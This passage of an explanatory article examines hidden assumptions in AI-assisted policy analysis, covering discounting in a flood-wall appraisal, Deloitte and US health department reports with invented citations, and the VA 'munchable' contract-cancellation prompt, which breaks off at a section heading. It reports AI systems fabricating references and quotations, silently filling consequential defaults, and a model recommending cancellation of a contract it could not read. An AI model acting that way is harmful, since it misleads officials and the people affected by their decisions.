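# Hidden assumptions in AI-built tools that inform policy decisions

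## What is a hidden assumption, and when does it decide the answer?

Governments rely on analysis to decide what to build, whom to pay and what to regulate. The analysis may be a spreadsheet comparing costs and benefits, a statistical study of whether a programme worked, or a two-page briefing for a minister. Whoever produces it has to make choices, such as which years of data to include, what counts as a poor household, and how much a benefit in 2060 is worth today. A hidden assumption is a choice that a result depends on but that the person using the result cannot see or has not examined. Such assumptions are older than computers, but officials and their consultants have recently begun to hand part of this work to AI systems, which make many of the choices themselves.

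### The vocabulary

A *model* is a simplified picture of some part of the world, in equations or code, that turns inputs into estimates. A labour ministry might use one to predict how many more people would enrol in a job-training scheme if the weekly allowance rose by ten pounds. The *estimand* is the quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. For the training scheme, it could be the average rise in yearly earnings among people who finished the course, which is a different quantity from the average rise among everyone who enrolled. A *specification* is one complete set of analytic choices: data, variables, exclusions, statistical model and test. In one specification for the scheme, an analyst would take tax records from 2022 to 2025, leave out trainees over 60, use a linear regression to compare the rest with untrained people of the same age and schooling, and test whether the difference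 in earnings could be due to chance. Changing any of these choices creates a different specification, which may give a different answer.

Now suppose the analyst dropped every trainee without a tax record, and the minister's summary doesn't mention it. The minister is relying on a hidden assumption that the people missing from the records did about as well as the others. *Framing* is the selection, order and wording of facts, which can change a reader's judgement even when every fact is true. For example, a summary could say that one trainee in five found a better job, or that four in five did not.

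An *AI assistant* is a general-purpose system that answers requests in ordinary language. An official might ask one to turn a table of enrolments into a dashboard. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text and code. A language model is an *AI analyst* when it carries out an analysis itself, writing and running code and reporting a conclusion. The ministry would give it the trainees' records and get back a conclusion about whether the scheme raised earnings. *Automation bias*, which researchers have measured in experiments, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, and so to miss its errors. For example, an official might forward the AI analyst's conclusion without noticing that the code counted some trainees twice.

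### Four places where an assumption can sit

An assumption can enter through the question, through the data and definitions, through the calculation, or through the wording of the result.

The question "Is this flood wall worth its cost?" leaves out alternatives such as restoring a marsh upstream or having the state buy houses. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the White House budget office's rulebook for weighing federal projects, tells agencies to compare alternatives, including doing nothing. The question also includes an assumption about whose gains count. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising proposals, defines social value as the value to residents of the United Kingdom, and OMB has agencies report effects outside the United States separately. If a wall pushes water across a border, the choice of whose gains and losses to count could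 affect the answer more than any number in the spreadsheet.

Definitions are harder to spot, because they look like data. Jacobs and Mulligan, in The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI*, discuss software that sorts public comments on proposed federal rules by "relevance". The ranking depends on somebody's definition of relevance, and an official who reads from the top of the list acts on that definition without seeing it. Their other case is EVAAS, a commercial tool for scoring teachers and school districts, which treats teacher quality as something that can't be observed directly but is reflected in the change in pupils' test scores from year to year. They cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's example of a teacher whose score could go from 6 out of 100 to 96 within a year. Even if the arithmetic is flawless, such scores depend on the decision to define teacher quality this way.

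The calculation includes the choices that specialists argue about, such as how to handle missing values, how many years to count, and which other factors to adjust for. There are more of these choices than an outsider would guess. In the experiments in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran and colleagues, 2026), each AI analyst received a hypothesis, a dataset and the main estimand. It then decided how to clean the data, transform the variables and handle gaps, and chose the control variables, the form of the equation and the estimation method. An official would probably think that a request supplying the hypothesis, data and estimand was fully specified.

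The last step is wording the conclusion, which is the part most people read. Bertran and colleagues required each analyst to end with "supported" or "not supported", and "not supported" covered inconclusive evidence as well as contrary evidence. That rule is reasonable for an experiment, but a minister who reads that the data do not support the claim that training raised earnings may conclude that the training scheme failed, when the evidence was only inconclusive.

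### A flood defence at two discount rates

Take a flood defence that costs 100 million today and prevents 6 million of damage at the end of each year for 50 years, with inflation already stripped out. The plain sum of the benefits is 300 million. Governments do not use the plain sum, though. They discount, which means that they give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. With a discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* in year *t* is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Adding up *n* equal yearly benefits gives a geometric series, which collapses into the annuity formula:

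Present value = *B* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)] / *r*

With 6 million, 50 years and 3.5 per cent, the fraction comes to about 23.46, so the benefits are worth 140.7 million today. Dividing by the cost gives a benefit-cost ratio of 1.41. At 7 per cent, the fraction is only 13.80, the benefits are worth 82.8 million, and the ratio is 0.83. Changing only the discount rate therefore turns the defence from a net gain to the public of about 41 million into a net loss of about 17 million. The higher rate reduces later benefits by a larger proportion than earlier ones. The 6 million of damage prevented in year 50 is worth 1.07 million today at 3.5 per cent and about 0.2 million at 7 per cent.

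The British government has used both rates. Its standard rate was 3.5 per cent from 2003 until the autumn of 2026, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. The Treasury announced in September that it would cut the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and the Chancellor confirmed the new rate of 3 per cent in the Budget (University of York, 2026). The Treasury updated the Green Book to match on 28 October.

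In the United States the 7 per cent comes from the 1992 circular, which sets it as agencies' base-case rate for public investment. The budget office replaced that circular in 2023 and reinstated it in April 2025 (OMB, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). The circular exempts water resource projects, including flood defences. For these projects, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) gave a rate of 3.25 per cent for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026.

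| Constant discount rate | Official use | Benefits today (millions) | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | UK standard rate since October 2026 | 154.4 | 1.54 |
| 3.25% | US federal water projects, fiscal 2026 | 147.3 | 1.47 |
| 3.5% | UK standard rate, 2003 to October 2026 | 140.7 | 1.41 |
| 7% | Most other US federal public investment | 82.8 | 0.83 |

A US agency would therefore approve the flood wall at the water rate and turn down a highway with exactly the same costs and benefits. (The British rows are slightly simplified, since British practice has been to lower the rate after year 30. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the study behind the British cut, recommended 3 per cent for 30 years and 2.5 per cent for the next 45. On that schedule the benefits come to about 156.1 million.)

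The Green Book defines a *switching value* as the value a key assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. For the discount rate in this example, it is about 5.6 per cent. A hidden assumption decides the answer when a reasonable person could defend values on either side of the switching value. If the wall cost 70 million instead of 100 million, it would pass at every rate in the table, and the choice of rate would change the ratio but not the decision. Other inputs have switching values too. At 3.5 per cent, the 100 million wall narrowly fails if it lasts 25 years instead of 50, because its benefits are then worth 98.9 million, so the estimate of the wall's lifespan can matter as much as the discount rate.

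### Assumptions and errors

An error is something a checker can correct against a fact. Every year the US budget office publishes a second set of discount rates, which follow the government's borrowing costs and are much lower. The 30-year real rate in the 2026 list is 2.0 per cent. OMB (2026) states in the covering memorandum that these rates do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. An analyst who looked up the circular, found that list and applied 2 per cent to the highway would report a ratio of about 1.89, which a checker could show to be wrong by citing the memorandum.

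No such sentence settles the choice between 3.5 and 7 per cent, because the two figures answer different questions. Freeman and Groom set out how the Treasury built up the British one, using a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *δ* + *μg* + *L* = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

Here *δ* is sheer impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, *μ* measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, and *L* allows for catastrophe. The formula expresses how much weight society should give its future relative to its present. The American figure approximates the pretax return on an average private investment, so it reflects what the money could have earned elsewhere. People have long disagreed about which approach to use, and someone can hold either view without being mistaken. In the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation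 of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, critics of the low rate used for water projects want one closer to the return on private capital, while its defenders reply that these are public works with long-lived benefits.

An assumption that rests partly on facts can become outdated and end up close to an error. The 2 per cent for growth in the British formula was the average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom judged it out of date and recommended 1.5 per cent. Governments also change the rule itself. For the appraisal of regulations, the White House moved from rates of 3 and 7 per cent to a uniform 2 per cent in 2023, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that it restored the old guidance in February 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* shows that the reversal changed the instructions for software that the US environmental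 agency provides for policy analysis. Users who follow those instructions adopt the new rates whether or not they have heard of the dispute.

A reviewer who reruns the code and compares each input with its source will catch the 2 per cent. They will correctly accept the 7 per cent, but may never tell the minister that it turned the result against the project.

### When an AI assistant builds the model

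Suppose an official asks an AI assistant to build a model showing whether a flood wall that costs 100 million and saves 6 million a year for 50 years is worth building. The official doesn't specify a discount rate, the year the benefits start, or whether flood damage will grow as the climate warms. The spreadsheet needs these values to run, so the assistant fills in defaults and returns a working file with a fluent explanation. The assistant would recommend the wall at a discount rate of 3 per cent and advise against it at 7 per cent. An assistant that learned mostly from text older than October 2026 could also easily supply 3.5 per cent as the current British rate, which would be out of date. Unless the official opens the file and knows which cell to look at, they may never learn that the assistant chose a rate.

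The assistant could ask what the user means, but *ConDABench* (2025) describes language models as answering by default unless they are specially trained to ask questions, which risks a confident answer to the wrong question. The ambiguity is often in ordinary words. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) gives the example of a request for "unusually risky loans with sustained delinquency". The resulting code may turn "unusually risky" into a fixed cut-off and "sustained" into a test on a single row of data. The code runs without errors, and nothing in the output shows that a different cut-off would have produced a different list.

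The defaults can be good. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some out of the instructions and checking whether the output met them anyway. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and results on these requirements were more likely to get worse after a model update. An official who repeats last year's request may therefore get different defaults. Putting all the requirements into a single prompt also made performance worse, though newer models may handle long instructions better.

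More recent work gives a somewhat more favorable picture of how systems handle vague requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts 1,922 responses from AI research agents, which search for material and write up an answer, into "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware". The researchers settled on these categories after reading about 192 of the responses and finding that some agents acknowledged the ambiguity and proceeded under explicit assumptions. An official can dispute an assumption that is written down, but not one hidden in an "Unaware" response or a choice too small for anyone to think of listing. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' decisions with a fixed checklist, about a third of 1,120 items fell outside it, and at least one such decision shifted a conclusion.

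Human analysts hide assumptions too. For more than twenty years, the standard British discount rate included a growth figure from the second half of the last century, and most readers of the appraisals that used it presumably didn't know. One of the York health economists remarks that people outside economics tend to treat discounting as a dry constant in a spreadsheet. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that independent research teams with the same data and the same hypothesis have disagreed even on the direction of an effect. In *Definitions, digital, and distance*, Freeguard warns that AI could favour what is easy to measure and carry old assumptions forward, but also holds that many flaws in policymaking are human.

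The difference is mostly one of circumstance. A departmental economist who builds the flood model usually knows the department's rules and can explain months later why the discount rate is 3 per cent. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* draws a similar contrast: human analysts use their knowledge of the process and the organisation's policies, while AI agents often have only the data and a thin description of it. An official who once had to commission that economist can also now produce the model alone in an afternoon, without anyone having chosen the discount rate. However, AI agents can log their choices as they go. Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use such logs to lay out analysis paths that are hard to observe in human research, but the logs don't help an official who receives only the final report.

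## Where does AI-made analysis already reach government decisions?

By the end of 2024, Australian officials were using AI assistants at several stages of preparing advice for ministers. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 senior public servants from 22 federal, state and territory agencies, held between November 2024 and January 2025. Some described using Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to write the first draft of a policy brief. Others asked Copilot or ChatGPT for a quick overview of an issue, its risks and possible solutions. Officials also used AI to find what past ministers and parties had thought about a subject, and to summarise public submissions on government proposals. Some put AI-written code into econometric models, which are statistical models used to estimate things like the effect of a tax on employment.

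All of these tasks involve choices that can decide the answer. A first draft determines which options the minister will hear about, and a summary of two thousand submissions depends on a judgement about which objections count as the same. In the consultation work, staff also summarised submissions by hand and checked how similar the results were. That check would catch a badly wrong summary, but it would not flag a grouping that both methods shared.

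The interviewees were more comfortable with internal uses like these than with uses that involved direct contact with the public or sensitive client records. That preference makes sense as a way to protect privacy or public trust. It is less reassuring about hidden assumptions, because an internal estimate of who would lose a benefit can affect far more people than a chatbot's clumsy reply.

Hart and colleagues recruited people who already knew something about AI in government, through public information, professional networks and referrals, so their interviews show which uses existed but can't show how common each one was. Use is also difficult to count because some staff used their own devices to access tools that their agency had not authorised or had even banned. One senior official had paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it for work on a personal iPad. Another complained that the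 public service was giving people Copilot while withholding ChatGPT and Claude. An agency that counts its licences or searches its own logs will miss tools used on personal devices, and a survey will detect them only if people admit to breaking the rules.

The assistants have also improved greatly since those interviews. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs has used a language model to help decide which contracts to review for cancellation, and Congress now has to deal with AI-written bills.

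### From the request to the decision

Suppose a British minister asks in November 2026 whether the flood wall from the discounting example is worth building, and the department passes the question to a consultancy. The department's letter doesn't mention that the minister would be just as happy to restore the marsh upstream, so that option is excluded before the analysis begins.

An analyst at the consultancy then types a request into an AI assistant but leaves out the discount rate, perhaps because the right one seems obvious. The assistant uses 3.5 per cent, the British rate until October, and returns a ratio of 1.41. The choice of rate is still easy to find at this point, because it is in a cell of the spreadsheet and the assistant may have mentioned it in the conversation.

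The analyst copies the ratio into a draft report and closes the conversation with the AI. The consultancy sends the department a PDF without the spreadsheet, so an official who wants to try a rate of 3 or 7 per cent has to ask for it. If the analyst used a personal account, the department may never be able to get the conversation.

An official cuts the report down to a two-page submission, possibly with the help of a second assistant, and leaves out the methods appendix. The minister reads that the benefits exceed the costs by 41 per cent. The minister can approve the wall or ask a question, but can't tell from the two pages what to ask.

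Each person in this story shortened what they received for the next reader, which is a large part of what officials and consultants are paid to do. Nobody lied or was especially careless, and ministers were reading two-page submissions long before language models existed. But when an AI assistant produces the first analysis, later questions about it may go back to an analyst who never made the choices behind it.

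Some of the Australian interviews suggest why later readers may not make up for this. One official worried that colleagues would defer to a tool, thinking "maybe it knows something that I don't". Another, who had become responsible for AI without being a specialist, expected more senior officials to be in the same position. Hart and colleagues also heard that experienced staff were now using AI to produce the first drafts that junior staff used to write. A junior official who drafts a brief by hand has to read the material, and can tell a superior where a number came from. Some of this knowledge is probably lost when junior staff stop writing the drafts, although the study didn't measure it.

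A short note can preserve some of the information lost along the chain. Hart and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that they asked Copilot to look for errors and hard-to-follow sentences in their report, and that it found no errors but suggested simpler wording. Readers therefore know what the tool did and can adjust their trust in the report accordingly. The published failures come from documents where readers had no such note, or learned about the AI only after someone found a mistake.

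### Deloitte's reports for Australia and Newfoundland

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cost it about 290,000 US dollars. The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss obligations such as attending appointments or applying for jobs. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) says a researcher noticed that the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

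Deloitte then produced a corrected version, which quietly appeared on the government's website. In it, the firm acknowledged using Azure OpenAI, a service through which organisations run OpenAI's models, but only after an outsider had found the errors. Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of the fee. It maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's substance, including its findings and recommendations.

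The Canadian case is larger. Newfoundland and Labrador was short of nurses and doctors, so its government paid Deloitte nearly 1.6 million dollars for a plan to address the shortage. The 526-page plan came out in May 2025 and advised the health department on matters such as virtual care and incentives to retain staff.

The *Independent*, a news outlet that covers the province, found in November 2025 that the report cited papers that did not exist. According to Paoli, some of these citations named real researchers, including people who told the outlet that they had never worked together. One was Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia, who had worked with only three of the six people listed as her co-authors on one of these papers. The report also cited an article in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy* that did not appear in a search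 of the journal's database.

Deloitte Canada admitted to using AI, but a spokesperson told Fortune that it "was not used to write the report" and had been used selectively to support a small number of citations. Nobody has disproved this account. The company promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. The report was still online two days after the *Independent* published its story. When Fortune's article appeared, neither the new premier's office nor the health department had commented publicly, and no refund had been announced.

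In both countries, Deloitte said that the false references made no difference to the conclusions. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain what the conclusions were based on. The *Independent* found that the Newfoundland report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses, which compare what a measure costs with what it achieves. Suppose such an analysis cites a paper for the claim that a retention bonus keeps a nurse in the job for two more years. If the paper doesn't exist, the figure came from somewhere else. A consultant may have had a good reason for it, or the AI assistant may have made it up along with the citation. If the firm deletes the reference and keeps the conclusion, the two years remain in the calculation as a hidden assumption, and readers no longer have a citation to check.

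### The US health department's funding notices

The American case involves a government department's own documents. Congress funds a Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, with $101 million for 2026. After administrative costs, three quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest to developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published two funding notices that required every applicant to teach "sexual risk avoidance", meaning abstinence, and "body literacy", by which the department meant knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later it ended most of the existing grants, according to Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), saying that the grantees' teaching did not fit the same priorities. Two counties and two non-profit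 organisations sued.

The notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told the court in a declaration that she could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of real articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned article on a journalism site, describes some of the real articles. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it for a point about how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, and the department had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

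Judge Christopher Cooper called this pattern of missing and unsupportive studies "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (19 August 2026). This was an inference, since the department had not admitted to using AI and nobody had produced a log or draft that proved it. A careless person working by hand can attach the wrong journal to a real title, but is less likely to cite two articles that do not exist. The inference is therefore reasonable, though it is weaker evidence than Deloitte's admissions.

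The false citations take up a few lines of Cooper's 61-page opinion and were not the deciding factor against the policy. Cooper had plenty of other objections. The department had not defined terms such as "normalizing" teenage sexual activity, so grant holders could only guess what it would allow. Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggested that it did not intend the larger fund for the same purpose. The department had also changed course without acknowledging the change or giving reasons.

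The body literacy requirement might have failed even if all seven references had been sound. Most of the money was for repeating programmes that had already proved effective, and the evidence before the court indicated that no existing programme centred on body literacy as the notices described it. The department had written of a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. The policy depended on the assumption that body literacy would reduce teenage pregnancy. Because the law required evidence, the department had to cite sources in the footnotes, which a lawyer could then check. If Congress had provided the money without requiring evidence, the notices could have made the same assumption without any citations to check.

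At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the notices by telling the court that not all of the teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible but refused to rely on them, because they came from the lawyer and not the notices, and a court may review only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. Somebody in the department may have understood the requirement in this milder way all along, but that understanding had no legal weight because the published text left it out.

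The preliminary ruling stopped the department from applying the new policy, including the notices, while the case continues. It did not restore the grants that had already ended, worth about 67 million dollars according to Common Dreams, because Cooper was unsure whether that power belonged to a different court. The government had hardly contested the record, and its lawyers had argued that an emergency proceeding left no room to discuss the merits fully. The two sides were still arguing in mid-September over the plaintiffs' request to hold the programme's funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

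This was the second such episode involving Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to HealthDay, The Washington Post found apparently AI-generated references in 2025 in the White House's "MAHA Report", a broad assessment of children's health that Kennedy had led. In that case too, outsiders inferred the use of AI from the references.

### South Africa, and bills in the US House

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents. These mistakes embarrassed governments including South Africa's. In England, a West Midlands Police report about visiting supporters included a football match that never took place.

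*AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a Politico report that error-filled bills written with AI are overwhelming the Office of Legislative Counsel in the US House of Representatives. The office's lawyers put members' proposals into legal language. The evidence of AI use here is a news report. The errors have reached people whose job is to find them before a bill becomes law, and the result so far is a heavier workload for the drafters.

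A drafting lawyer is much more likely to notice a reference to a repealed section of law than a default chosen by an AI assistant. Suppose a member of Congress asks an assistant for a bill to help small farms, and the assistant defines a small farm as one with less than 200 acres. The lawyer will probably assume the member chose that threshold and edit only the wording around it. The member may assume it is the standard legal definition. The bill could then reach a vote without either of them realizing that the assistant chose the figure.

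### Why invented citations don't measure hidden assumptions

The Deloitte and health department cases came to light because somebody looked for a source and found it wasn't there. This is about the easiest check a reader can make of a long report, taking a few minutes with a library catalogue. It gives a fairly clear answer and doesn't require the spreadsheet or the code. Tomblin Murphy didn't need the catalogue, since she knew what she had written.

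A modelling choice is harder to check. A reader who doubts the flood wall's benefit-cost ratio has to get the working file, find the discount rate, know the rule for setting it and redo the calculation. Even then, the reader may find nothing false to report, so a newspaper is much less likely to cover it.

Scandals over nonexistent sources are poor evidence of how often an unexamined assumption decides a report's conclusion. To take invented numbers, suppose governments receive 1,000 AI-assisted reports in a year, 20 of them cite a source that does not exist, and somebody checks the references in a quarter of all reports. The public will hear of about five cases, all of them about citations, whether an unexamined assumption decides the conclusion in 30 of the reports or in 300.

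Invented papers are also more likely to be found when someone has a reason to check. Talmor represented clients who had lost their grants, and the *Independent* was investigating its own provincial government. A report with no opponents, on a subject few academics follow, could contain just as many without anyone noticing.

Australia has a much older example of a mistake that checking for fake sources can't catch. Several officials whom Hart and colleagues interviewed brought up Robodebt, a scheme that accused welfare recipients of owing the government money. Robodebt did not involve a language model. For many recipients, it calculated the debt by spreading their yearly income evenly across every fortnight, which only makes sense for people with steady pay. It took court cases and a royal commission to fully expose what had gone wrong. One interviewee attributed most of the scheme's problems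 to people who had failed to take their existing obligations seriously, which fits the idea that a simple assumption can go unchallenged for years when no one involved has to defend it.

Deloitte's Australian report was published with an invented quotation from a court judgment, although the firm had prepared it for a paying client and the judgment was available to check. If the people who handled the report did not check a quotation, they probably did not test the assumptions in its analysis either. That is a guess about one report, and other departments may be far more thorough.

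A false reference is also a poor guide to which reports contain a bad assumption. If Deloitte Canada's account is right, AI only helped with some citations, and people may have done the rest of the analysis carefully. Another consultancy could have an AI assistant build its entire model and then ask a librarian to check the bibliography. That report would look more reliable than Deloitte's, but its conclusion might still depend on a number that nobody had chosen. False references should become rarer as assistants get better at finding real sources, but that would not show that the assumptions behind the figures had improved. To find those assumptions, an outsider needs the code or the instructions that produced the result.

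## What did the assumptions in the Veterans Affairs contract tool do?

In March 2025, a software engineer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs wrote a script that used a language model to find contracts the department could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". A source gave the script's code and the results of some early runs to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Roberts and Coleman then reviewed the script's instructions to the model with experts in AI and government procurement for *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*.

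### Ninety thousand contracts in thirty days

The White House set the deadline in an executive order dated 26 February, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency” Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025). The order gave each agency head 30 days to review the agency's existing contracts and grants. Agency heads were to end or change them "where appropriate" to cut spending or make it more efficient, and to advance the administration's policies. They could also exempt contracts in writing, after consulting the White House budget office and the agency's team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran.

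The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), the department said it had roughly 90,000 contracts, worth more than $67 billion. Its press secretary later said it had 76,000. Reviewing 90,000 contracts in 30 days means reviewing 3,000 a day, including weekends.

Sahil Lavingia joined the department for DOGE on 17 March, eleven days before the deadline. He had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company, and had worked in software for nearly 15 years, but he had no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. ProPublica reports that he finished the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them. The blog post *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes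 his complaint that security rules stopped him from installing Git or Python, two basic programming tools, on his government laptop. He also had to use an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it.

### The system prompt

A prompt is a written instruction to a language model, and a *system prompt* is a standing instruction meant to shape all of the model's answers. Lavingia's script sent each contract to the model twice with the same system prompt, first to extract basic facts and then to get a verdict. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the ProPublica analysis and the wording of the instructions.

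The system prompt contained instructions to describe briefly who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. It also listed things to cancel, including diversity programmes, work that the department's own employees could easily do, and "soft services" such as data management. Lavingia was therefore assuming that a model could collect the facts neutrally even when its prompt included the rules for what to cancel. The experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model, but nobody has measured how much they did so here.

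Another assumption concerned contracts that set terms in advance and let an agency order goods or services as needed. Lavingia told the model to "be more aggressive about termination" for these contracts unless they covered core medical services or benefits processing. But whether an agency uses this type of contract has little to do with whether a hospital needs the work.

Some of the instructions also conflicted. The prompt lists "healthcare technology management" among the soft services to cancel, but later protects the "maintenance of critical medical equipment". Healthcare technology management is the usual hospital term for maintaining medical equipment. A biomedical engineer would have spotted the conflict, but the model had to resolve it separately for each contract.

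### The extraction pass

In the first pass, the model had to fill in ten fields, including the vendor, a description and the total value, and to write "Not found" for any it couldn't fill. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it would be closer to 1,700. According to a comment in the code, the cutoff was meant to stay within the model's input limit. This puzzled the experts, because OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text.

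The cut-off rests on the assumption that a contract's opening pages show what the work is and why it matters. According to ProPublica, those pages contain only sparse summary information. The second pass used the same cut-off, so it couldn't recover anything the first had missed.

The tool also got contract values wrong. Lavingia had the model extract each value from the contract's text, although public databases such as USASpending already held accurate figures. Sometimes the script used an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model extracted an unrelated number. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

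The wrong values came from the assumption that the contract text was a good enough source. Lavingia acknowledged the errors but said that the department's staff later corrected them. A wrong value could also have affected a verdict, because the prompt told the model to flag maintenance contracts whose prices seemed excessive but gave no guidance on what a normal price was. For example, a $35,000 repair contract would look very expensive if the model read its value as $34 million.

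### The verdict pass

In the second pass, the model sorted contracts by how far removed they were from patient care. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work the department's own staff couldn't take over. The model was to label contracts at these two levels not munchable, and those at level 2 and above, "multiple layers removed from veterans care", munchable.

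The only obvious place on this scale for a company that supplies an internet connection is level 2, because it is neither a nurse nor a consultant. The model marked several contracts for office internet services as munchable. In one case, its reasons were that the service was far removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it themselves. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, told GIJN that the scale had a "baked-in assumption" that anyone unlike a bedside nurse was not directly involved in care. Doctors and nurses need a great deal of support to treat patients, but the prompt didn't explain which support was essential or which contracts the law required. The model also marked a core part of the department's purchasing system as munchable.

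The prompt also left the model to interpret key terms. It never defined "core medical", and it gave two lists of examples for "direct patient care". The short list had examinations, procedures and giving medication. The longer one added items such as supplying wheelchairs and "essential therapeutic services with proven efficacy", without explaining what counted as proof. These terms mattered because nearly every justification the model wrote included some form of "direct patient care".

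The prompt's exceptions covered 17 kinds of audit, inspection and review, but the model still marked many audit and compliance contracts as "munchable". In one justification, it described the services as essential to accurate medical records and billing but still classed them as a soft service. The prompt also included an instruction to distinguish medical from psychosocial support. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, pointed out that it didn't specify which to keep.

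The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the presumption that the department could do the work itself. The prompt listed ten kinds of service as easy to bring in-house, including call centres, basic IT support and training. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, objected that such services are often cheaper to buy, and that doing them in-house could draw staff away from patients. The department also had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees. Lavingia himself said he didn't want to cancel contracts if that meant hiring a lot of people.

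This presumption predated the tool. The department had announced in early March that it was typically cancelling contracts for work it could do itself. According to VA, the employees responsible for a contract helped judge whether the department could do the work in that earlier review. The tool instead relied on a fixed list and a model that received a few pages of the contract.

The clearest failure involved a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The model wrote "Not found" in every field and still marked the contract munchable. Its justification was that it had no evidence of essential medical work and was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices for employees and patients. If the model had read that sentence, the rule protecting critical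 equipment maintenance might have saved the contract.

This outcome depends on whether someone has to justify keeping a contract or cancelling it. The instructions ProPublica analysed allowed an "N/A" verdict for changes to existing contracts, but not for contracts the model couldn't identify. The model therefore had to answer yes or no without the information it needed, and its answer was to cancel. One extra line telling it to send such contracts to a person would have removed the problem.

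### Corrections in one direction

A section near the end of the prompt, headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors", has three items. Managing drugs over their lifecycle is munchable, but supplying them is not. Backup administrative roles are munchable because they duplicate work. Extensions of renovation contracts are munchable unless they relate directly to patient care. All three address cases where an earlier version flagged too little. Lavingia thought they probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough".

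Each correction may have been right by the standards of the people who made it. But a tool that sorts contracts can make two kinds of mistake, sparing a contract the department doesn't need and flagging one it does. If people look only for the former, they add rules that make the model flag more, and broad rules also catch contracts that the department needs. Take an invented batch of 1,000 contracts, of which the department needs 800:

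| | First version | After one-sided correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded contracts flagged | 140 | 180 |
| Unneeded contracts missed | 60 | 20 |
| Needed contracts flagged | 80 | 140 |
| Total mistakes | 140 | 160 |

After the corrections, the tool makes more mistakes, and 44 per cent of the contracts it flags are ones the department needs, up from 36 per cent. The people making the corrections conclude that it has improved because they see the number of missed contracts fall from 60 to 20. Somebody would have to check a sample of the flagged contracts as well to notice the extra mistakes.

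The prompt also contained 17 exceptions that favoured keeping contracts. Some of these may have started as corrections too, although nobody labelled them as such. They may instead reflect department policy, since the March announcement had spared outside certification services.

### From the list to the cancelled contracts

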